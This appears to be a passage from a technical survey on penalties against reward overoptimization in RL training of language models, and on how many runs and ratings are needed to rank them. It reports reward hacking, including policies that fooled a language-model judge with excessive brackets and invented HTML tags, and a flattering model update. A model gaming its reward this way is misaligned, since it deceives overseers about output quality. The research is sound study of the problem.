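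The effect of a given β also depends on whether the KL penalty is part of the reward or the loss. In the usual PPO set-up, described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the reward includes a KL penalty at each token and the reward model's score at the end of the response. An early token is therefore also penalized for all the drift that follows, which *DeepSeek-R1* warns may discourage long responses. GRPO puts the penalty directly in the loss, usually token by token, so each token is penalized only for its own drift. According to *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), token-level penalties became popular as reasoning models began to write longer responses.

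Clipping limits how far a policy moves in one batch, but the changes compound across batches. With a 20% limit, a token that reached the limit in every batch would become a thousand times as likely after 38 batches. *DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raises the upper limit to 28%, which reduces the number of batches needed to 28. In its first reinforcement-learning stage for R1, DeepSeek allowed an elevenfold rise per batch, so the same increase would take three batches.

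The learning rate also roughly limits how far the weights can move. The Adam optimizer typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate in each update, so 10,000 updates at DAPO's rate of 10⁻⁶ could move it by about 0.01. Low-rank updates, which Sun and colleagues suspected act as a regularizer, restrict the directions in which the weights can move.

Some laboratories also return to earlier weights partway through training. After R1's first stage of reinforcement learning, DeepSeek fine-tuned its original base model on about 800,000 examples, then began a second stage. About 600,000 of those examples were reasoning samples from the policy it had just trained. This resembles the restarts that worked best in Wolf and colleagues' gold-model experiment. The new policy learns from selected outputs of the old one but doesn't start from its weights, so the KL penalty is only one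 of several things that limit drift in a large pipeline.

### Estimating chi-squared over long responses

A chi-squared penalty on whole responses can become extremely large when responses are long, because it averages the probability ratio between the policy and the reference policy, while reverse KL averages the logarithm of that ratio. At 0.01 nats per token, a 2,000-token response has a log-ratio of 20, which makes the policy e²⁰, or about 485 million, times as likely to write it as the reference policy was.

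Suppose the log-ratio is roughly normally distributed across responses. If its mean, which is the KL, is 20, its standard deviation is about 6.3, because the inverse ratio must average 1 over the policy's own responses. A batch of 512 responses then gives an estimate of the KL with a standard error of only 0.28. The true chi-squared divergence is about 2 × 10¹⁷, and it comes mostly from responses with log-ratios near 60, which occur about once in eight billion samples. An estimate of the chi-squared divergence from 512 responses would typically be about a thousand times too low, and one or two responses would determine most of the gradient.

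Capping the ratio would stabilize the estimate, but the penalty would then stay constant for ratios above the cap, where chi-squared is supposed to be strictest. Because of the same instability, the reweighting experiments described earlier used weights raised to the power 0.001, which made the weights almost equal.

Even an exact estimate would be of little use at this much drift. With a correlation of 0.8 between proxy and gold reward, Laidlaw and colleagues' guarantee would rule out a loss in gold reward only if the proxy reward rose by about 290 million standard deviations. Reducing chi-squared to 9, as in the earlier example, would limit the policy's drift to about 0.0006 nats per token. For a 48-token summary, by contrast, 0.01 nats per token gives a chi-squared of 1.6, which is easy to estimate and small enough for the guarantee to be meaningful.

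An alternative is to calculate chi-squared for each token and add up the results. In this example the sum is about 40, or twice the KL, so when drift is spread evenly over the response, the penalty behaves like KL with a doubled coefficient. It would still penalize a single token whose probability had jumped a thousandfold much more heavily than KL does. It could therefore catch an exploit that depends on a few unusual tokens, but not one that gradually changes the style of the whole response.

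Token-level penalties take too much memory if they require storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position. *EMA Policy Gradient* calculates KL exactly for the most likely tokens and uses a sample for the rest, which keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. A similar method might work for token-level chi-squared.

### Moving the reference policy

DeepSeek replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so R1-Zero had 26 reference policies in succession. NVIDIA replaced it when validation scores fell or stopped improving, and restarted the optimizer at the same time. When NVIDIA extended its first run without a reset, scores on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply, whereas training after a reset brought further gains. Because each reset changed both the reference and the optimizer, it's unclear from this comparison which change helped. *EMA Policy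 Gradient* updates the reference more gradually, using a moving average of the policy's weights.

In theory, resetting the reference model weakens the KL penalty. If every interval reached the KL-penalized optimum, i intervals would multiply a response's probability by exp(i·r/β) before rescaling, as would one run with a coefficient of β/i. DeepSeek's coefficient of 0.001 over 26 intervals would then equal about 0.00004 with a fixed reference.

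Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) tested this in a gold-model experiment in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Ackermann also led the reweighting study. They trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, with an 8B gold model as the judge. For a 1B policy, resets raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no coefficient with a fixed reference matched that. Two other policies gained 8 and 16 points, while the fourth went from 82.5% to 82.0%.

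Their explanation is that training past the point where the reward levels off moves the policy into a flat region, where small changes to its weights barely affect the reward. As the 1B policy settled in each interval, the proxy also became more accurate on the policy's current responses, so the next interval began with a better proxy even without retraining. The benefit did not carry over to a second task, which used AlpacaFarm prompts, with GPT-4.1 Nano supplying the preferences and judging the results. There, resets scored 17.4% against 16.9% for a tuned KL penalty with a fixed reference at 0.5B, 27.1% against 27.6% at 1.5B, and 49.2% against 52.8% at 3B.

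Frequent resets would shrink the difference between KL and chi-squared, as relabelling in short rounds would. When each interval moves the policy only a little, the two penalties differ mainly by a constant factor. An output that became 1.3 times as likely in each of DeepSeek's 26 intervals would end up about a thousand times as likely, but both penalties would stay small in every interval. A laboratory that resets its reference often therefore has less reason to try chi-squared.

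Resets also remove any limit on total drift. With a learned reward, this weakens the protection against responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. It matters much less when the reward comes from a program that checks arithmetic, because the program is no less accurate on unfamiliar text.

### Which runs keep the penalty

*Ring-Zero* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), from Ant Group and three Chinese universities, describes the largest run with a published recipe, which trained a trillion-parameter model. The table compares this run with those already described and with the French company Mistral's training of its first reasoning models, reported in *Magistral* (2025).

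| Run | Reward | KL penalty | Reference policy | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 671B | Program checks | Kept, 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps | Balance exploration and stability |
| DeepSeek-R1, second stage | Program checks, with learned rewards added for the last 400 of 1,700 steps | Most settings carried over from the first stage, which used 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps in the first stage | As above |
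| NVIDIA, 1.5B | Program checks | Kept, 0.0001 | Replaced when validation scores fell or stalled | Stability and varied output |
| Ring-Zero, first stage, 1T | Program checks | Kept, 0.0001 | Replaced every 400 steps | Prevent excessive drift but keep the anchor relevant |
| Ring-Zero, second stage | Correctness, judged by a language model in later training | Dropped | None | A penalty would restrict exploration |
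| DAPO, 32B | Program checks | Dropped | None | Long reasoning departs from the initial model anyway |
| Magistral, including a 24B model | Program checks | Dropped | None | The policy drifts regardless, and a reference copy costs compute |

*UloRL* (2025), a method for training on very long outputs, also drops the KL penalty, following DAPO. Ackermann and colleagues report that the GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 teams dropped it and that the Kimi team kept it for stability. A team that drops the penalty in one stage may still use it in another. In *Lecture 9* of his RLHF course, Lambert lists Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 among open recipes with a DPO stage, and the DPO loss has a KL penalty built in.

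The reasons for dropping the KL penalty are weaker than they look. If a policy drifts far despite the penalty, the coefficient was too small to stop it, but the drift may still be harmful. The DAPO team also did not isolate the effect of removing the penalty. Its changes together raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30% to 50%, but its published step-by-step comparison does not include removing the penalty.

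The teams also disagree about when a penalty helps. NVIDIA's researchers argue that the case for dropping it applies mainly to base models, and that a model already fine-tuned to reason benefits from keeping it. Ring-Zero's team did the reverse, keeping the penalty while training the base model and dropping it after fine-tuning the model on its own best reasoning. Accuracy on AIME 2026 then rose from 88.1% to 92.5%, but the team had at the same time changed how the loss weights long responses.

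In a separate test on a 104B model, Ring-Zero's team found that training collapsed without a KL penalty and remained stable with one. The software that generated responses and the software that updated the weights gave slightly different probabilities for the same text, and without the penalty this discrepancy grew until the reward crashed. This is good evidence for using a KL penalty at large scale, but it concerns numerical stability, not overoptimization of a learned reward.

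Even runs that keep a KL penalty may not apply the reverse KL used in the gold-model literature. DeepSeek, NVIDIA and Ring-Zero's first stage all use GRPO's KL estimator inside the loss, and Laidlaw and colleagues' KL baseline uses the same formula. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) confirms that, for responses sampled from the current policy, the gradient of this estimator is that of forward KL.

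In the survey's formula for NVIDIA's method, the penalty adds β(π_ref/π − 1) to the weight on each token's gradient, with β set to 0.0001 in NVIDIA's run. However much more likely a token becomes, this term never falls below −0.0001, but it rises to about +0.1 for a token whose probability has fallen to a thousandth of its original value. The penalty therefore does almost nothing to stop a token from becoming too common, but it helps preserve tokens that are disappearing. This may be why these teams emphasize varied output and stability when they explain its benefits.

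### Checked answers and learned rewards

Ackermann and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the type of reward matters. They trained the same small models on GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems, with either a program or a 1.5B language model judging the answers. The language model was given the correct answer. They also tried *gradient regularization*, which replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the size of the gradient and so steers training toward flat regions. The table gives accuracy on test problems in percent, with standard deviations where they ran three seeds.

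| Reward | Policy | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5B | 3.0 | 52.1 ± 0.3 | 44.2 ± 1.2 | 56.2 ± 1.0 |
| Program | 1.5B | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Language model | 0.5B | 3.0 | 20.7 ± 3.8 | 24.2 ± 1.7 | 41.0 ± 2.8 |
| Language model | 1.5B | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

When a program checked the answers, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger model's. When a language model judged them instead, the larger model scored 55.5% with the penalty and 1.9% without it. Without the penalty, policies learned to fool the judge with excessive brackets and invented HTML tags. A laboratory that tested the penalty only with program checks would reasonably drop it, and its training could then fail badly with a weak judge.

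Ring-Zero's team also switched to a language-model judge once the problems became too hard for simple matching. The later stages of training had no KL penalty, but the team saw no such collapse. Their judge had 80B parameters and could compare each response with a reference answer, so it was probably much harder to exploit than the 1.5B judge. Neither experiment is good evidence about rewards for helpfulness, where there is no reference answer.

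Accuracy can still decline when a program checks the answers. When Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1.5B model on harder mathematics with no penalty, accuracy on the easiest fifth of problems rose from 87.0% at step 250 to 87.9% at step 1,000. It fell in the other four groups, including from 15.2% to 14.3% on the hardest fifth. With gradient regularization, accuracy rose in all five groups over the same period.

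A third kind of reward comes from the model's own confidence in its answers. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compared training on such rewards with and without a KL penalty. The penalty slowed the growth of confidence and the loss of variety in the 7B model, but only moderately reduced the eventual collapse in the 1.5B model. A weak penalty mostly delays collapse when the reward favours it.

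The best public evidence on learned preference rewards at large scale is a short passage in *DeepSeek-R1*. DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses. Another of its models, DeepSeek-V3, labeled the pairs, much as a gold reward model does in overoptimization experiments. It judged each pair four times, and the researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner and balanced the lengths of the preferred and rejected responses.

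When DeepSeek trained a policy against this reward model, the reward kept rising while performance on Codeforces fell. The company therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 steps of R1's second stage and warned that more steps might lead to reward hacking. This is overoptimization in a large laboratory's pipeline, even though DeepSeek had carefully filtered the labels. But Codeforces measures programming, not helpfulness, so part of the decline could reflect lost skills rather than answers that people would like less. DeepSeek also did not compare different penalties.

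If the second stage kept the first stage's batch size, those 400 steps covered about 205,000 responses, compared with 5.3 million in R1-Zero's run against program checks. Lambert reports that in Bai and colleagues' earlier experiment with split preference data, improvements stopped carrying over to the held-out reward model after about 150,000 samples. The medical policies that Mahmoud and colleagues trained against checklists also peaked within a few hundred steps at two of the three sizes. These counts aren't strictly comparable. Still, developers seem to deal with overoptimization of learned rewards mainly by keeping training short, so there is little public evidence about how any penalty performs over thousands of steps against a learned reward.

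Overoptimization is harder to detect when training combines several rewards. In his discussion of the flattering GPT-4o update, Lambert suggests that reinforcement learning will always favour whichever objective is easiest to improve. This happened on a small scale in the GSM8K experiments, where the program rewarded both correct answers and correct formatting. Without regularization, the 0.5B policy concentrated on formatting to the detriment of accuracy. If a pipeline combines program checks with a learned reward, its average reward and benchmark scores could both look healthy while the policy exploits the learned reward.

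### Closed laboratories and missing alternatives

Closed laboratories disclose much less. In March 2025, the DAPO team complained that OpenAI and DeepSeek had concealed key training details in their reports on o1 and R1. DeepSeek has since published its KL coefficient, clipping limit and reset schedule in a revised report. After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI described the rewards it had combined and the tests it had run, but gave no penalty coefficient or reference policy. Anthropic published a coefficient of 0.001 in 2022, for models that are now several generations old. Lambert calls the KL penalty the main way to limit overoptimization in practice, but outsiders can't check whether this holds for current models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

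None of the recipes in the table uses chi-squared or any other alternative to KL. This is weak evidence against the alternatives, partly because the recipes aren't independent. UloRL follows DAPO, which Magistral's team also cites, and Ring-Zero uses the same 400-step reset interval as DeepSeek. Teams also choose methods that take little compute and are already in their software, and KL, unlike chi-squared, is easy to estimate for long responses. A laboratory that had tried chi-squared and rejected it would have little reason to publish the result.

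More importantly, these runs mostly use a program to check answers, and chi-squared should be least useful with that kind of reward. A rare response with a high reward is usually a good one if a program has confirmed the answer, whereas with a learned reward the high score might be the reward model's error. Chi-squared would suppress the response in either case. DAPO raised its clipping limit from 20% because a token with a probability of 1% could reach only 1.2% in one batch, which held back rare but valuable steps in reasoning. Ring-Zero's team also wanted to amplify unlikely tokens as strongly as possible.

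The absence of alternative penalties is still some evidence against them. Mistral's team adopted DAPO's higher clipping limit within three months, so a penalty that brought large and easy gains on reasoning tasks would probably have spread too. Learned rewards have had no comparable test, because none of these reports compares two divergences against a learned reward.

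## How large an experiment is needed to confirm a ranking

A test of two divergences against a learned reward would have to detect small gaps. In the gold-model experiment that Laidlaw and colleagues ran, tuned chi-squared led tuned KL by 1.33 percentage points in win rate and 0.13 points in gold reward. If the true gaps are that size, confirming them would take about 22,000 comparisons and roughly 36 training runs per regularizer, whereas the experiment had five runs of each.

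These figures assume the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. At that significance level, the test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding a difference if the regularizers are equally good. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) defines power as the chance of detecting a difference that exists.

### Counting ratings

If two policies win fractions p₁ and p₂ of their comparisons with a fixed baseline, each policy needs

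n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

comparisons, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For 52.83% and 51.50%, this is 7.84 × 0.499 / 0.0133², or about 22,000. At the $242 that Dubois and colleagues paid for 805 human comparisons, the cost is about $6,700 per regularizer.

Comparing the same two policies directly, instead of each with a baseline, would reduce the number of comparisons needed from 44,000 to about 11,000 in total. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the better policy would win 51.3% of these direct comparisons. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) recommends such targeted comparisons when systems are close in quality.

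The formula also assumes that the comparisons are independent, which fails if 805 prompts supply all 22,000. Each prompt would then appear about 27 times, and repeated ratings can't average out the fact that some prompts happen to suit one policy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of prompts that separates the two kinds of noise:

n = 7.84 · (ω² + σ₁²/K + σ₂²/K) / gap².

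Here K is the number of ratings per prompt for each policy, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of single ratings, and ω² measures how much the gap between the policies varies from prompt to prompt. Raising K does not reduce ω². If each policy's chance of winning is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, detecting a gap of 1.33 points requires about 740 prompts even with unlimited ratings when the two policies' chances correlate at 0.9, and 3,700 when they correlate at 0.5. For a fixed number of ratings, it is more efficient to use more prompts and rate each policy once on each. With a correlation of 0.9, about 15,500 prompts rated this way would be enough.

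Ignoring this kind of dependence can make results look more precise than they are. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the naive standard error was a third of the correct one, equivalent to overstating the sample size ninefold. Raters can also create dependence. Dubois and colleagues had 16 raters, so each would supply an average of about 1,400 of the 22,000 comparisons. If every rater judges both policies equally often, differences in general leniency cancel, but a rater's preference for one policy's style does not.

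Ratings from a simulated judge cost almost nothing, but they may be biased. Wei and Jia (2021), in *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, describe automatic metrics as biased but less noisy than human ratings, which they describe as unbiased. They estimate that BERTScore, a metric based on a language model, would rank 8.6% of pairs of translation systems in the wrong order even with unlimited text to score. A gold model could likewise measure a one-point gap very precisely and still get its direction wrong.

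### Counting training runs

For gold reward, the corresponding formula uses the standard deviation across seeds, s:

n = 7.84 · (s₁² + s₂²) / gap² = 7.84 × (0.07² + 0.27²) / 0.13² ≈ 36 runs per regularizer.

This figure is rough. The published rewards are medians over five seeds, but the formula is for means, and a median of five normally distributed scores is about 20% noisier than their mean. The standard deviations are even less certain. Five seeds are compatible with a true standard deviation for KL of anywhere from 0.16 to 0.78, which would change the figure to 14 runs or 280. Because KL's scores vary more, giving KL more of the runs is also more efficient. 43 KL runs and 11 chi-squared runs would be as informative as 36 of each.

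With only five runs per regularizer, an experiment has about an 18% chance of finding a significant difference when the true gap is 0.13. The measured gap would have to exceed 0.24 to be significant, so any significant result would overstate the true gap, at more than 1.8 times its size.

The same experiment provides better evidence that chi-squared is more *consistent*. If the scores are normally distributed, a standard test of whether the two spreads, 0.07 and 0.27, differ only by chance gives p ≈ 0.02. The test doesn't account for the fact that Laidlaw and colleagues picked each coefficient after seeing its results.

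Five runs can also suggest a difference where none exists. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) describes ten runs of one algorithm with identical settings on a simulated running task. Splitting them into two groups of five produced an apparent difference with p = 0.0016.

The spread between seeds varies widely across language-model experiments. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, reports a standard deviation of about 5 points. With that spread, confirming even a 5-point gain takes 16 runs per method, and confirming a 2-point gain takes almost 100. *PRIOR* (2026) and *MLToolBench* (2026) report much smaller spreads for models trained to use tools, as does *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) for models trained to write code. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35B model to reason in Greek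 and found a large spread. The last column below applies the formula to a gap of 1.33 points. The smaller numbers in that column are slightly too low, because a few runs give a poor estimate of the spread.

| Experiment | Standard deviation across seeds, points | Runs per method for a 1.33-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 32B | 0.2 to 0.5 | 1 to 3 |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency*, 7B | 0.7 to 1.0 | 5 to 9 |
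| *PRIOR*, 7B | 0.19 and 1.08 for the two methods | 6 |
| *MLToolBench*, 35B | 0.6 and 1.0 for the two methods | 6 |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, 35B | About 4 | 160 |
| Verma | About 5 | 220 |

All of these standard deviations except Verma's come from only three seeds each. Three seeds can be enough when the gap is large. In *MLToolBench*, one method led the other by 20.8 points, and its worst run easily beat the other's best.

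Reducing the spread can take less compute than adding runs. Verma found that a version trained with 4-bit weights had about a third the standard deviation of the usual 16-bit version, which cut the number of runs needed for one claim from 56 to about 7.

### Why more ratings cannot replace more runs

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) bases most of its results on a single trained model per condition, because evaluating a model more thoroughly takes few resources compared with training another. But thorough evaluation only establishes which of two trained policies is better. If training with another seed would have reversed their order, the result is weak evidence about the penalties used to train them.

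With k runs and N ratings divided equally among them, the squared standard error of a regularizer's average win rate is

s²/k + p(1 − p)/N.

Extra ratings shrink only the second term. The table shows the chance of detecting a 1.33-point gap if s is 1 point. An s of 1 point is plausible because the win rates of Laidlaw and colleagues' five chi-squared runs spanned 2 points.

| Runs per regularizer | Power with 22,000 ratings per regularizer | Power with 220,000 |
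|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 15% |
| 5 | 39% | 53% |
| 10 | 53% | 80% |
| 20 | 64% | 97% |

Spreading the original 22,000 ratings over ten runs raises the statistical power by 39 percentage points, while keeping one run of each regularizer and spending another $60,000 per regularizer on human ratings raises it by one point.

### What a high rank correlation can hide

An experimenter might hope to avoid all this by showing that the testbed and people rank methods in nearly the same order. In the made-up example below, a simulator and human raters score eight systems.

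| System | Win rate, simulator | Win rate, people |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with chi-squared | 54 | 53 |
| PPO with KL | 53 | 54 |
| Best-of-16 | 49 | 50 |
| Expert iteration | 45 | 46 |
| Fine-tuned on many examples | 40 | 42 |
| Fine-tuned on few examples | 36 | 37 |
| Older model | 25 | 30 |
| No fine-tuning | 10 | 7 |

The Spearman correlation is 0.976, but the simulator gets the one comparison between penalties wrong. Adding another 12 weak systems, all ranked correctly, would raise the correlation to 0.998 without making the simulator any better at choosing a penalty. AlpacaFarm's correlation of 0.98 has the same limitation.

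Real comparisons show the same pattern. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tested how well AI models predict the effects of changes at companies, and its ranking of 12 models correlated at 0.92 with their ranking on real changes. But the model ranked second on the benchmark came fifth on the real changes, because several models had nearly equal scores. For summarization systems, Deutsch and colleagues found that BERTScore's rank correlation with human judgment fell from 0.77 across all pairs to 0.42 among the 20% of pairs with the closest scores. Including systems of very different quality can also inflate a correlation. In *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), removing outlier systems lowered the correlation between human ratings and BLEU, a translation metric, from 0.85 to 0.58 for English to Kazakh.

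*STRABLE* (2026) derives the expected agreement between two independent benchmarks and shows that, as the benchmarks grow, the remaining disagreement comes mainly from the pair of systems with the smallest gap. Suppose a simulator and human raters have identical preferences on average, and one policy truly leads another by 1.33 points. With 805 independent comparisons per policy, each evaluation would order the two correctly only 70% of the time, and the two evaluations would agree with each other only 58% of the time. A single disagreement about close competitors is therefore weak evidence against a simulator. A high overall correlation is also weak evidence in its favor.

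### Average gain and the risk of collapse

Comparing averages works well when runs scatter evenly around a typical score. But in the Greek reasoning experiment, two of three identical runs scored near 76 and the third scored 68.7, which looks more like an occasional failure than ordinary scatter. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) warns that the actual error rates of common statistical tests can differ from the stated ones when runs violate the tests' assumptions.

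Rare failures can outweigh a small average gain. Laidlaw and colleagues' worst KL run had a win rate about 40 points below the KL median. A collapse of that size in one of every 30 runs would lower the average win rate by 1.33 points, as much as the gap between the tuned penalties. The median of five runs would usually not reveal such collapses.

Five runs per method can't establish that KL runs collapse more often. If exactly one of the ten runs was going to collapse regardless of method, there was an even chance it would be a KL run. One collapse in five runs is compatible with a true collapse rate anywhere from 0.5% to 72%, and no collapses in five is compatible with any rate up to 52%.

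Collapse rates therefore need their own test, which compares proportions instead of average scores. Distinguishing a 20% rate from a 5% rate takes about 70 runs per regularizer, and distinguishing 5% from 1% takes about 280. An experimenter would need 59 runs without a collapse to show with 95% confidence that a penalty's collapse rate is below 5%, and would also need a second judge, because a gold model can miss a collapse.

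Collapse matters less to a developer who trains ten small policies and keeps the best than to a laboratory that can afford only one large run. That laboratory might reasonably accept a lower average gain to reduce the risk of collapse.

### A feasible design

A staged experiment could minimize the number of large-model runs. In the first stage, the experimenter tunes every regularizer on small models, with the same number of coefficients and seeds for each. The penalties should range from too weak to prevent collapse to so strong that the policy barely changes. The experimenter also measures how wide a range of coefficients works for each regularizer.

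The experimenter then trains new runs at the chosen coefficients with fresh seeds. The tuning runs shouldn't count in the final comparison because the best of nine noisy scores is usually partly due to luck, especially for a penalty whose scores vary more.

Before training these new runs, the experimenter should write down which two penalties to compare, how many runs to train, what counts as a collapse, and the smallest gap that would change a developer's choice. That gap largely determines how many runs are needed. Detecting a gap of 0.30 in gold reward takes about 7 runs per penalty, compared with 36 for a gap of 0.13. Comparing every pair among six regularizers would take 15 tests, and correcting for the extra chances of a false positive would require about 80% more runs per regularizer.

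Next, the experimenter changes one part of the testbed at a time: the judge, the size of the models, the source of the samples and labels, or the length of the run. Each change requires new tuning, since even switching from simulated to human labels changed AlpacaFarm's best KL coefficient tenfold. With the original testbed, this makes five settings, instead of the 16 needed to test every combination. This design would miss a reversal that appears only when two parts change together, such as a larger policy in a longer run. Showing that chi-squared's lead has *changed* by 0.13 also takes about twice as many runs per setting as showing that a lead of 0.13 exists, because the experimenter has to measure two gaps instead of one.

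The table gives the number of runs for two penalties, with nine coefficients and three seeds per coefficient during tuning.

| Stage | Runs to detect a gap of 0.13 | Runs to detect a gap of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning in five small-scale settings | 270 | 270 |
| Comparison with new seeds in the same settings | 360 | 70 |
| Large-scale check, three runs per penalty | 6 | 6 |

Only KL and its strongest rival would be tested at large scale. If the standard deviation between runs there is 1 point of win rate, three runs per penalty give 80% power only for gaps of about 3 points or more. Large models may vary less, as the 32B coding models did compared with the 7B ones, and a standard deviation of 0.3 would reduce the detectable gap to 0.9 points. The 35B Greek model is a reason not to count on this. Six large runs probably couldn't confirm a one-point lead, but they could reveal a large reversal.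 They could also reveal a penalty that collapses half the time, since three runs would have an 88% chance of including at least one collapse.
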